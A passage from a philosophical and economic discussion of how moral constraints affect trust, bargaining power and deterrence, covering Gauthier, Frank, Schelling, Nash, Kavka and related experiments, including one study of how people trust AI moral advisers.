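The later calculation also leaves out a case, in which two constrained agents meet and only one recognises the other. The one who does keeps the deal and the other does not, so one constrained agent exploits another by accident. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model. Suppose each constrained agent recognises another nine times in ten, independently. Both then recognise each other in 81% of meetings, and exactly one does in 18%. Gauthier's formula treats that 18% as mutual defection, worth 1 to each agent, and gives an average of 2.62. But in those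 meetings one agent gets 5 and the other 0, an average of 2.5, so the correct overall average is 2.89. With these payoffs, the correction favours constraint. If the betrayed agent got −4 instead of 0, accidental exploitation would average only 0.5, less than the 1 from mutual defection, and the correction would count against constraint.

Franssen also discusses which values of *p* and *q* are possible. An agent cannot set them separately, because suspicion lowers both. Suppose a trusting agent recognises nine in ten honest partners but also trusts three in ten cheats. If others like her judge as she does, *p* is 0.81, *q* is 0.3 and the ratio is 2.7. If they all become warier, they might recognise only seven in ten honest partners but trust only one in ten cheats. Then *p* is 0.49, *q* is 0.1 and the ratio is 4.9. In a population that is half constrained, this wariness widens constrained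 agents' lead over straightforward ones from 0.06 to 0.24. Yet it lowers a constrained agent's own payoff from 1.66 to 1.44, which matters if the aim is to achieve her goals and not to outdo her rivals.

Being able to read people is also not enough. Suppose she correctly sees that he is constrained but believes he can't read her. She will expect him to defect as a precaution, so she will defect first. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* concludes that everyone's ability to detect dispositions has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that the others know, and so on. Gauthier's condition does not include this requirement.

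Franssen's main objection concerns *r*. Gauthier lets one agent choose her disposition while everyone else's is fixed, so Franssen argues that the result applies only to a single rational newcomer among people who simply follow rules. If two rational agents are both choosing, each has to guess what the other will choose. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, constraint is the better choice only for someone who gives the other more than a one-in-five chance of choosing it too. The formula doesn't determine which guess is right. Franssen finds that both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

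The calculation also assumes that people deal in pairs, so that a constrained agent can cooperate with one person and refuse another. Many agreements don't allow this, and spotting cheats is less useful when they are hard to exclude. An athlete who suspects one rival of doping can't take the drug against him and stay clean against the others. Similarly, a port can't easily deny its lighthouse's light to the one shipowner who wouldn't pay for it.

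### Conscience as a commitment

Gauthier's agent becomes trustworthy by reasoning. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argues that emotions can also make people trustworthy. He imagines a talented cook and a shrewd manager who could do well by opening a restaurant together. The cook could take kickbacks from suppliers and the manager could falsify the accounts, and neither could catch the other. If both care only about money, they will foresee the cheating and never open. If both would feel too guilty to cheat, and each can see this in the other, they will open the restaurant and both make money.

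In the prisoner's dilemma, guilt changes the payoffs. Betraying a cooperator brings 5 and cooperating with one brings 3, so someone whose guilt feels as bad as losing more than 2 does better by cooperating, which makes them a conditional cooperator. A large enough payoff can still outweigh guilt of a fixed size, so such guilt is not a strict side constraint. Someone whose guilt is equivalent to losing 3 will refuse to betray a partner for 5 but will do it for 7.

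Guilt that nobody could perceive would only cost money to the person who felt it. Frank therefore looks for signs of emotion that are hard to produce at will, such as blushing, tone of voice and movements of facial muscles that few people can control. He asks readers to imagine that they have lost an envelope containing $1,000 and their address, and to think of someone, not related to them by blood or marriage, who they are sure would return it. Most people can, though they have usually never seen that person in such a situation, so their confidence must rest on something else.

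Frank's theory allows for the effort of reading people. Suppose that a careful check reveals a partner's disposition for certain. In the standing dilemma, a constrained agent who learns that her partner is a cheat can defect and get 1 instead of 0. If checking lowers her payoff by 0.1, it is worthwhile only when more than one partner in ten is a cheat. Where nearly everyone is honest, people have little reason to look closely, so the few cheats go undetected.

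### Can people tell?

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) tested the idea in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*. They had students meet in groups of three and talk for up to half an hour. Each student then went to a separate room, played a single prisoner's dilemma for money with each of the other two, and predicted what each would do. The researchers added a random amount to each student's total winnings so that nobody could work out who had betrayed whom.

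About 74% of the choices were cooperative, so random predictions of cooperation would have been right 74% of the time, and random predictions of betrayal 26% of the time. The students' predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time and their predictions of betrayal 57% of the time. The chance of doing this well by luck was less than one in a thousand.

The students were therefore translucent in Gauthier's sense, but by his own test, people who read each other no better than these students would do better as straightforward maximizers. The percentages imply that players expected cooperation from about 89% of those who cooperated and about 60% of those who betrayed. If two cooperators recognise each other independently, *p* is roughly 0.79. With *q* at 0.60, *p*/*q* is about 1.3. When 74% of people are constrained, the standing payoffs require a ratio of about 2.2, and adding accidental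 exploitation doesn't close the gap.

This comparison is rough. Some of the students who betrayed may have been constrained maximizers who expected their partners to betray them. The experimenters also assigned partners, whereas in ordinary life people can choose whom to deal with and often know them for years. Still, half an hour of conversation was evidently far from enough to expose most cheats.

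Later experiments suggest that people predict betrayal better if they know about the game before they talk. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, also had students converse in threes, but did not tell them about the prisoner's dilemma until afterwards. The students predicted one another's choices no better than chance. Crossed arms, leaning back and touching the face or hands, which earlier researchers had proposed as signs of a cheat, did not predict betrayal either. But Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We Can See Inside*, found that players who knew about the game in advance made accurate predictions after meeting face to face. Players who know about the game can ask for a promise and watch how the other person gives it. If this explains the difference, people detect a particular intention more readily than general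 character, and a constrained agent should benefit most where she can discuss the deal itself.

### Whom people choose to trust

A person's moral opinions are easier to discover than her conscience. *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. Participants read about someone who had judged the sacrifice right or wrong. Some then played a trust game with that person, in which one player decides how much money to hand over, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return.

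Across five studies, participants rated people who rejected killing one person to save several as more moral and trustworthy, preferred them as partners and entrusted them with more money. A constraint against killing therefore increased trust in an unrelated matter. Participants may have reasoned that someone who would push a stranger off a bridge to save enough lives would also keep their money if there were a good enough reason.

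*Trust, Trolleys and Social Dilemmas* (Bostyn and Roets, 2017) reports two similar studies, run independently, that also recorded how the people being judged behaved, which makes it possible to check whether the trust was justified. The first used a trust game. The second used a public goods game, in which each player can contribute to a common pool that benefits everyone. In both, players put more trust in those who rejected the sacrifice, but those people cooperated more only in the public goods game. In the trust game they returned no more than others did, so rejecting the sacrifice did not predict the behaviour their partners cared about. This benefits the agent, who gets the trust whether or not she deserves it, but partners who keep track of what they get back will eventually stop giving it.

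A much larger experiment tested willingness to harm separately from concern for everyone's welfare. In *Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders during a Global Health Crisis*, Everett, Colombatto, Awad and colleagues (2021) told 23,929 people in 22 countries about leaders who took sides in dilemmas about the COVID-19 pandemic. Leaders who endorsed harming some people to save more lost trust, both in what participants said and in what they did when money was at stake. Leaders who endorsed helping everyone equally, whatever their nationality, gained trust. Utilitarians hold both views, but participants seem to have objected to the missing constraint on harm rather than to the impartial goal.

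People also consider how someone reaches a decision. In *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and colleagues, 2016), players decided whether to help another person at some cost to themselves. They could first find out exactly what helping would cost. Afterwards, an observer decided how much money to entrust to the player. More players helped without checking the cost when they knew the observer would see whether they had checked. Observers trusted these players more than those who checked and then helped, and the players who hadn't checked did return more money. A second experiment, which measured how long players considered the cost, gave the same results.

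Someone who checks how much she would have to sacrifice before agreeing to help shows that a large enough sacrifice would have stopped her. A partner in a larger deal then has to wonder whether the stakes have reached that point, as with a threshold constraint. Helping without checking can lead to a large sacrifice, but it is evidence that the helper wasn't weighing the sacrifice at all. Unlike in the trust game of Bostyn and Roets, the trust here was warranted.

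These reactions extend to machines. *People Expect Artificial Moral Advisors to Be More Utilitarian and Distrust Utilitarian Moral Advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies in which 2,604 participants assessed moral advice from humans and AI systems. Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, and trusted both less when the advice was utilitarian. They also expected AI to favour utilitarian decisions. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser thought they were more likely to disagree with it in future than with a human who had given the same advice. An AI adviser with a real constraint against sacrificing people may therefore have to overcome the expectation that it lacks one. However, ratings of an unfamiliar adviser are weaker evidence of trust than handing over money, and people may judge an adviser differently after using it for a year.

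### The English Crown after 1688

A government that borrows is in the dealer's position in the trust game. Once it has the money, it would rather not repay, and lenders who foresee this will refuse to lend or demand high interest. North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) argues that the English Crown escaped this position by losing power.

*The paradox of power* (Mechanick, 2026) retells their account. The Stuart kings inherited large war debts, spent more than they collected and disliked asking Parliament for taxes, so they forced wealthy subjects to lend to them. In 1604–5 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and it still owed £20,363 of that in December 1609. The Crown also sold monopolies and titles and seized goods for less than their market value. Parliament restricted monopolies by statute in 1624, but the king could grant exemptions from the law,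 use his own courts, and dismiss judges who ruled against him. Lenders therefore had little reason to rely on his promise to repay, even if he meant it when he made it.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William III and Mary II, Parliament controlled the royal finances and the Crown could no longer dismiss judges at will. These limits on the Crown were credible partly because Parliament's supporters had just removed a king, and partly because the Crown also benefited from them. According to North and Weingast, government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while William fought a long war against France. The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

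The Crown was bound by outside limits rather than by conscience, and anyone could read those limits in the statutes, so lenders had less need to judge the king's character. Mechanick describes a modern agency that could not bind itself in this way. The American office that subsidised semiconductor factories under the CHIPS Act offered contracts that it would administer at the government's discretion. Some uneasy applicants asked that courts hold the office to a standard of reasonableness, as in commercial contracts, but its lawyers concluded that it had no authority to accept the stricter standard.

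Interest rates fit North and Weingast's account less well over the whole period than a comparison of the first and last rates suggests. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, tracked British borrowing costs from 1690 to 1790. Rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and political instability. They also moved together with rates in Holland, which had no recent constitutional change, so some of the eventual fall must have had causes common to both countries. Britain's debt per person remained below Holland's until about 1780. Clark (1996), in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth*, found no break around 1688 in private returns on land and similar assets, though the account predicts one if property had become noticeably safer.

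The volume of lending is harder to explain away. A borrower whose debts multiply more than tenfold in nine years, during a war, would normally expect to pay much more or find no lenders. William paid a high rate, but he got the money, and forced loans had never raised a comparable sum. The higher taxes that Parliament now granted account for part of this, because they gave lenders a visible source of repayment. Mechanick also allows that the promise to repay was only one of several causes. If the limits did help, lenders seem to have come to trust them slowly, as one government after another kept to them. William, who accepted the limits, borrowed at up to 14%, and George II's ministers could borrow at 3% forty years later.

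## How limits on acceptable terms and on threats change a bargain

Lenders trusted the English Crown more once it could no longer default at will. Trust can decide whether two parties make a deal, and a moral limit can also affect who gets the larger share.

Suppose dealers A and B each own one stamp of a matching pair, and the stamps will sell for 100 units more together than apart. They both gain if they agree on how to divide the 100, and otherwise neither does.

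### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties will choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. He measured each gain from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Here the disagreement point is 0 for both, so if A gets *x*, the product is *x*(100 − *x*). This is 900 if A gets 90, 2,400 if she gets 60, and 2,500 if she gets 50. The Nash solution is therefore 50 each.

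Nash derived this rule from several conditions he thought a reasonable settlement should meet. Two of them are that parties in identical positions should get the same, and that ruling out divisions the parties would not have chosen anyway should not change the result. So if A cannot accept less than 40, she still gets 50.

Now suppose A has promised her business partner that she will not settle for less than 60. She never breaks a promise, and B knows it. The product is now largest, among the divisions A can still accept, when A gets 60 and B gets 40, which is still better for B than nothing.

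The promise is less useful to A than a good alternative would be. If another collector offered her 60 for her part in the deal, her disagreement point would rise to 60. She and B would then split the remaining 40 equally, giving her 80. With the promise, she gets only 60, and nothing if the talks fail.

### Binding oneself to get more

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Schelling built a theory around the idea that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". When both sides know that many different terms would be better than no deal, each knows that the other could give way and still gain. The advantage therefore goes to the side that visibly cannot give way.

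In his best-known example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him a total of $22,000, so he would refuse. The seller can see this and does best to take $16,000. The forfeit has to be more than $4,000, the buyer's gain from buying at $16,000. With a forfeit of $3,000, he would still be willing to pay almost $17,000.

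Organisations can also limit the terms they are able to accept. A union that wants $2 an hour may persuade its members that the employer can afford it and that only an incompetent negotiator would accept $1.60. The negotiators then cannot accept much less than $2 without losing their positions, and the employer knows it.

Someone who always keeps her word needs no such arrangements. Schelling imagines a sect whose members treat the words "cross my heart" as binding. If everyone knows who belongs to it, a member can make a truly final offer, whereas an outsider who calls his offer final is only bargaining. The honesty that persuaded collectors to send the dealer their stamps would therefore also help her hold out for a better price.

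A promise to a third party is weaker, though, if the other bargainer can pay the third party to cancel it. The seller of the house can threaten to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing, and then offer the third party a little to cancel the bet. In the same way, B could offer A's partner a few units to release A from her promise. If A instead believes it would be *wrong* to take less than 60, B has nobody to pay off.

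Schelling also thought that a commitment is more convincing if it rests on a principle. He found it hard to imagine a union firmly committed to $2.07½ an hour, since $2.02¼ would do nearly as well. But a union committed to cost-of-living increases might arrive at exactly that figure and hold to it, because giving way would discredit the principle in later negotiations. The other side can respond by disputing what the principle means. If it shows that a term such as "productivity" is ambiguous, nobody can tell whether a concession breaks the principle, so the principle no longer makes the commitment convincing. A clever opponent may therefore persuade an agent that is open to moral argument to make concessions it would not have made under pressure.

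### When both sides are bound

If two members of the sect bargain face to face, the first to name a price wins, but if they bargain by post, each may sign a final offer before receiving the other's, and then there is no sale. Moral principles are like the offers sent by post, because each party already holds them when the two meet. Unlike a schemer, someone with a fixed principle can't choose to stay flexible after finding that the other side has already committed.

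If B's principles also forbid him to take less than 60, the two dealers cannot agree:

| | B free | B bound to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A free** | 50 each | A 40, B 60 |
| **A bound to 60** | A 60, B 40 | 0 each |

Let *s* be the chance that B is bound. If A is free, she averages 50(1 − *s*) + 40*s*, or 50 − 10*s*. If she is bound, she averages 60(1 − *s*). She does better being bound only when *s* is below 0.2.

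The threshold depends on how much bound people insist on. If their limit is *L* instead of 60, being bound is better when *s* is below (*L* − 50)/50. For a limit of 90 this is 0.8, because a free agent gets only 10 from someone who insists on 90 and so loses little by insisting on 90 too. A greedy limit can therefore be better than none for the person who holds it, even when such limits are common, but everyone does worse when they are. When *s* is 0.8 and the limit is 90, bound and free agents both average 18.

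Two agents who both insist on at least 50 will never clash. In this model, though, they do no better than free agents, who already get 50 from each other, and they do worse than free agents against anyone who insists on 60. This limit only helps an agent that would otherwise get less than half.

Vincent Crawford published a formal model of clashing commitments in 1982. Each bargainer announces a demand before learning how costly it will be to back down, and then learns only her own cost. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011), Crawford showed that if high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement. The dealers' example suggests why. Suppose each can announce a demand of 60, and each announcement has a one in ten chance of binding. Since 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.2, each does better to announce whatever the other does, so both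 announce, and one time in a hundred both are stuck with their demands. If the chance were three in ten, a dealer who expected the other to announce would do better not to.

In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) studied commitments that never fail but cost a little to make. In their model, either one party gets everything or, in the only symmetric equilibrium, the two will probably fail to agree. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 and a commitment costs 1. A party can commit to taking all 100 if the other is uncommitted, but if the other has already committed to taking 100, she will get nothing and might as well save the cost. In the symmetric equilibrium, each is uncertain whether the other will commit, and does equally well by committing or staying uncommitted. If two uncommitted parties would split the 100 evenly, each must commit with 98% probability. Committing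 then brings 100 × 0.02 − 1 = 1, and staying uncommitted brings 50 × 0.02 = 1. They fail to agree 96% of the time, and each expects to gain only 1.

The outcome is hardly better if commitments sometimes fail. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, describe a later version of the model in which both sides then try to claim everything. Trying loses a side nothing if the opponent succeeds, since it would get nothing anyway, and wins it the whole amount if only the opponent's attempt fails. If attempts succeed 80% of the time, 64% of deals collapse because both sides succeed.

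These bargainers can bind themselves to any demand, and they choose the greediest they can, but few moral principles require an agent to take everything. Clashes are also less likely if people understand how strongly the other side is attached to its demands. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), a bargainer can retreat from a demand at a cost that rises with the amount conceded. Suppose A demands 60 and B demands 50, and backing down costs B one unit for each unit conceded. If B accepts A's terms, B gets 40 minus a cost of 10, which leaves 30. If A demands 80 instead, accepting would leave B with 20 − 30 = −10, so B would rather have no deal than give in.

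Bargainers who know all this have reason to choose compatible demands. Dutta finds that they agree at once if they know each other well enough to abandon any plan that both would rather change. In the simplest version, with two equally patient bargainers who both face a large penalty for retreating, their shares approach the ratio of their penalties. If A's penalty is one and a half times B's, she gets about 60 and he gets about 40. A strong conscience can therefore increase A's share without a clash, but only if B knows how strong it is.

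In a larger group, the others may leave out a demanding member. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* compares voting rules for groups whose members can commit to rejecting anything below a chosen minimum. If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium in which some of the gains are wasted. Majority rule has no such equilibrium, presumably because a majority can do without anyone who asks for too much. This protects the group but not a member whose principles make her hard to satisfy.

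### Stubborn people and their imitators

So far B has known whether A is bound. If he can't tell, she has a reason to pretend to be bound. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) give each bargainer a small chance of being a stubborn type, who always demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Free bargainers imitate stubborn ones in the hope that the other side will give in. This leads to a war of attrition, in which both sides hold out until one gives up.

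Suppose stubborn people on either side demand 60, each dealer has a 1% chance of being stubborn, and each month of delay reduces the value of a deal by about 5%. B can get 40 now by giving in. If he waits a month, he loses 5% of that, or 2 units, but gains 20 if A gives in first, so he is willing to wait only if she has at least a 10% chance of giving in that month. The same is true of A. In equilibrium, each gives in at about that rate, and one of them gives in after five months on average. After 46 months every free bargainer would have given in, so two dealers still holding out must both be stubborn and will never agree.

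A free bargainer expects 40, the same as if she had given in on the first day. Delay uses up 20 of the original 100. A stubborn bargainer expects very slightly less than 40. She really will refuse anything below 60, but free bargainers imitate her so well that B has no reason to give in to her any sooner.

A milder demand works better. Suppose A imitates people who insist on 55, and B still thinks there is a 1% chance that she is one of them. B can now get 45 by giving in, so he loses more by waiting, and he gains only 15 if A gives in. He will wait only if she is giving in at about 15% a month. Since free bargainers in A's place now give in faster, holding out becomes convincing evidence of stubbornness sooner. This puts B at a disadvantage, and in equilibrium he gives in at the start about 40% of the time. A expects 46 and B expects 45, both more than when she demanded 60.

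Abreu and Gul show that if stubborn people are very rare but make a wide variety of demands, delay disappears, and two equally patient bargainers get half each. Other models of weak commitment also tend towards an equal or nearly equal split. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) study commitments that lapse at random. The parties agree when one side's commitment lapses, and the faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness always increases the risk of breakdown. The only equilibrium is an even split, unless the players differ, for instance because one is more averse to risk and so gets less. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, finds that as both sides' power to commit shrinks to nothing, the outcome approaches a generalized form of Nash's solution, which allows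 for unequal bargaining strength.

### Fairness rules in the ultimatum game

Many people refuse terms they consider unfair. Economists study this with the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. In the usual version, both get nothing if the responder rejects it. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. But Chlaß and Miettinen, citing Güth and Kocher, report that offers average 40–50% of the money and responders are very likely to reject offers of 20% or less.

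A responder who rejects an offer of 20 out of 100 behaves like a bargainer who cannot accept less than some minimum, and responders as a group benefit from this. But in an anonymous game, the proposer cannot tell what this particular responder would reject. Her fairness rule therefore only costs her money, as guilt does when nobody can perceive it, although it helps other responders get better offers.

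Chlaß and Miettinen tested what happens when the proposer can see the lowest offer the responder will accept. In their experiment, 288 students in Jena, Germany, divided €12 over 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In the ordinary version, the responder chose her minimum and the proposer made his offer without seeing it. In a second version, he saw her minimum before making his offer, and she could not go back on it. In a third, both players could commit to a minimum at the same time, and both saw the results before the proposer made an offer.

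Responders earned €1.24 more on average when proposers could see their minimums, and the difference grew to about €2.30 by the last round. By then, proposers weren't earning significantly less than in the ordinary game. Most of the responders' gain came from deals that would otherwise have collapsed, since agreement was 21 to 26 percentage points more likely with visible minimums.

A purely self-interested responder who can commit herself should demand €10, because the proposer gets only €2 if he refuses, but none of the responders did. Most demanded about half, even though proposers in the ordinary game readily claimed well over half for themselves. Chlaß and Miettinen think the best explanations are reciprocity and a concern that both sides should have similar opportunities. If so, the moral outlook that led responders to refuse a small share also kept them from demanding a large one.

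This moderation also prevented the clashes that Ellingsen and Miettinen's models predict. When both players could commit, almost all eventually demanded €5 or €6, and they hardly ever made incompatible demands.

People who want to be fair can still disagree about what fairness requires. In this game, an equal split of the money gives each player €6. But the proposer can point out that he would have had €2 anyway, so only €10 is in question, and an equal split of that leaves him with €7 and the responder with €5. If he insists on €7 and she insists on €6, they need €13 but have only €12.

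The students' rules were not very strict, either. Responders lowered their secret minimums by roughly 60 cents over the 16 rounds, which suggests they weighed fairness against money and did not treat it as a side constraint. Partial commitment may also win smaller concessions. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a minimum and a penalty for backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to make the minimum credible, but many responders chose a smaller penalty.

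### Giving up threats

A rule against threats affects the bargain through the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to bargainers who can threaten each other. Each first chooses what it will do if there is no agreement. These threats determine the disagreement point, and the two then bargain from there.

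Suppose B can threaten to destroy 30 units' worth of A's other stamps, losing 10 himself, and A refuses on principle to threaten him in return. If they fail to agree, she ends up with −30 and he ends up with −10. The Nash solution now maximizes (*x* + 30)(110 − *x*), where *x* is A's share of the 100, and this is largest when *x* is 40. The threat lowers A's share from 50 to 40 even though B does not carry it out.

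| Who can threaten | If bargaining fails | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A 0, B 0 | A 50, B 50 |
| Only B | A −30, B −10 | A 40, B 60 |
| Both, with equal threats | A −40, B −40 | A 50, B 50 |

In general, A gets 50 plus half the difference between her disagreement payoff and B's. A threat by B therefore increases his share only if carrying it out would hurt her more than him. If it would reduce his payoff by 35 and hers by 30, she would get 52.5, and he would do better to make no threat.

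A moral rule against accepting unfair terms can thus raise A's share, because B can no longer expect her to agree to them. A rule against making threats lowers her share, because B no longer has to fear what she will do if the talks fail. The rule against threats is one of the constraints against attack, while the rule against unfair terms is closer to the constraints against yielding, since it matters when the other side is in the stronger position.

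A can still use some forms of pressure. Schelling distinguishes a threat to do something one would rather not do from a statement of what one will want to do. A can tell B that she will walk away from a bad offer, if that is true.

If both dealers refuse to make threats, each gets the same settlement as if both had made them, and a breakdown does less harm. Suppose one negotiation in ten breaks down by accident. Two dealers who make no threats get 50 each when they agree and nothing when they don't, so they average 45 each. If both make threats, they still get 50 each when they agree, but they lose 40 each when they don't, which lowers their average to 41.

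How much A loses by being the only one with such a rule depends on whether B would carry out his threat. Once the talks have failed, destroying her stamps would leave him 10 worse off. Nash assumes that bargainers carry out their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that this assumption is much less of a problem if the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. A should therefore expect to lose more to someone she bargains with every year than to a stranger. Her loss also depends on whether she could have made a credible threat of her own. If not, she would have got only 40 even without the rule.

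A limit on what she accepts could make up for her rule against threats. If B knows that she will take nothing below 50, even when he threatens her, the Nash solution goes back to 50 each, which he prefers to losing 10. But if he doubts her, or has already bound himself to carry out the threat, she will get no deal and lose 30.

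## Deterrence, extortion and the limits of a clean conscience

Threats can shift the terms of a deal, but many are meant to deter an attack or extort a payment. A state that threatens to retaliate if attacked wants its rival to believe that it would do harm, and a strict conscience makes that harder to believe. When a kidnapper threatens to kill a hostage unless someone pays, that person wants him to believe that she would rather suffer the harm than give in. A strict conscience makes her refusal more credible.

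### What an attacker has to believe

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 30 from retaliation. If he thinks the chance of retaliation is *r*, his expected gain from attacking is 10 − 30*r*, so he holds back if *r* is above one third. If he knows the agent refuses all retaliation, *r* is zero and he expects to keep the full 10.

A constraint may not weaken the agent if a potential attacker is unsure whether she holds it. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that she is a pacifist, and that anyone else would retaliate four times in five. Then *r*, his estimate of the chance of retaliation, is 0.4, and he doesn't attack. Other people's readiness to fight protects her as long as he can't tell her apart from them.

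Her constraint may also permit some retaliation, such as strikes on the attacking forces but never on his cities. If he would lose 15 from such a strike, he holds back only if he thinks the chance of one is greater than two in three. If he would lose less than 10, he will attack even if he is certain that she will retaliate.

### Kavka's paradoxes

The cases are harder when only the threat of a wrongful act would deter the attacker. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nuclear power that can probably prevent a devastating attack only by really intending to retaliate, since leaks or spies would expose a bluff. The intention would very likely work, but if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation knows that it would then have conclusive moral reasons to hold back.

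Kavka argues that it would be right for the nation to form this intention, although it would be wrong to carry it out. That contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, which he finds, at least implicitly, in Aquinas, Kant and Bentham. The principle seems obvious because a man who intends to commit murder seems as bad as a murderer, even if his victim dies of a heart attack just before he can act. But people normally intend an act because they want to do it or want its results. Someone who forms a deterrent intention may have no wish to carry it out. She wants the intention to deter her rival, and if it does, she never has occasion to act on it.

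Kavka's argument assumes that when a disaster involving grave injustice threatens, one should do whatever has the best expected results, provided that this involves at most a small risk of doing something absolutely forbidden. He adds the proviso so that people with absolute side constraints can accept the assumption. They can still reject his conclusion, but only if their constraints cover intentions or risks as well as acts.

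A good person who accepted the conclusion would have trouble following it. If she regards the reasons against retaliating as conclusive, she can't rationally plan to ignore them, however firmly she tells herself she will. A vengeful person could easily form the intention to retaliate. So an agent who is reliably constrained against retaliating can't sincerely threaten to do it, even if she sees nothing wrong with threatening.

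She could hand the decision to someone vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. If she can do neither, Kavka argues that it might be right for her to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education that would make her willing to retaliate. Someone already corrupt in this way might even do wrong by reforming. Kavka suspects that we would most admire a person who sincerely tried to corrupt herself and failed, although her failed attempt would not deter the attack.

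He expects such situations to be rare, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working. But an agent who is also under a constraint against lying can't bluff. At most, she can stay silent and leave her rival guessing. Her honesty is a disadvantage, because a rival who asks what she would do will learn either the truth or that she won't answer.

### Is it rational to carry out a failed threat?

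In 1984 Gauthier tried to remove the non-moral form of the paradox by arguing that retaliation could be rational too. Suppose an attack would do a nation 100 units of harm, and retaliating would do it another 20 and achieve nothing. The chance of attack is 50% if the nation doesn't intend to retaliate and 10% if it does. Forming the intention therefore reduces its expected loss from 50 to 12 (0.1 × 120).

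MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs Gauthier's argument about such cases. Intending to retaliate serves the nation's aims best, so the intention is rational. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so retaliating must also be rational, unless circumstances have changed in a way the nation did not foresee. The nation, like the constrained maximizer who keeps a bargain, acts on the disposition that it was best to have.

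MacIntosh also presents an objection by the philosopher Mark Vorobej. Once the attack has come, the intention to retaliate can no longer deter it, so the best disposition from then on is not to retaliate. A rational agent would switch to that disposition, and an agent who foresees switching cannot sincerely intend to retaliate. Gauthier could reply that an agent who would switch deters nobody, but this only shows that it would be useful to be unable to switch. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour similarly hold that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment ensures the threat will be carried out.

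Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, withdrew his defence. His new test is whether carrying out a commitment leaves the agent better off than if she had never made it. An assurance of help usually passes. With the standing payoffs, a farmer who receives his neighbour's help and returns it gets 3, compared with 1 if neither had helped.

Threats normally fail the test. Gauthier imagines two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. Suppose the lane is worth 20 to each and costs 10 to maintain, so sharing the work gives each of them 15. One farmer proposes to leave the work to the other, and she threatens to let the lane decay. If he stops anyway and she carries out the threat, both get 0. Had she never threatened him, she would have maintained the lane by herself and got 10. An agent has to carry out a threat only when it hasn't worked, whereas a promise has already brought her what she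 wanted by the time she has to keep it.

If Gauthier's later view is right, a constraint against retaliation weakens an agent less than it seems to, because an unconstrained twin also has trouble making its threats credible. The twin's advantage is that an attacker may still fear its anger, its mistakes or its concern for its reputation. The twin may also gain more from a standing policy than from a single threat. Gauthier gives the example of a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. Even if one threat fails, the policy may have gained the firm more than it cost.

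### Judging the intention and the risk

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sides with Kavka against Gauthier's original defence. He thinks one can consistently approve of the intention to retaliate and condemn the retaliation, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. The same person may form the intention for admirable reasons and stand ready to commit a massacre. Lewis calls such a person a strange mixture of good and evil, and sees no need for a single verdict on him.

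But Lewis denies that real nuclear deterrence is paradoxical. After a large attack, a commander would not know how much of his country was left, or whether a counterattack might disarm the enemy or stop the war. His intention can therefore be to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right. Lewis thinks this intention is frightening enough to deter, since even a strike confined to the enemy's unfired missiles would destroy much else.

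In terms of the earlier example, Lewis is claiming that the attacker would lose far more from permissible retaliation than the 10 he hopes to gain. This is plausible for a superpower, but a shopkeeper facing a gang, or a small country with a few missiles, may have no permissible way to make the aggressor lose as much as he stands to gain.

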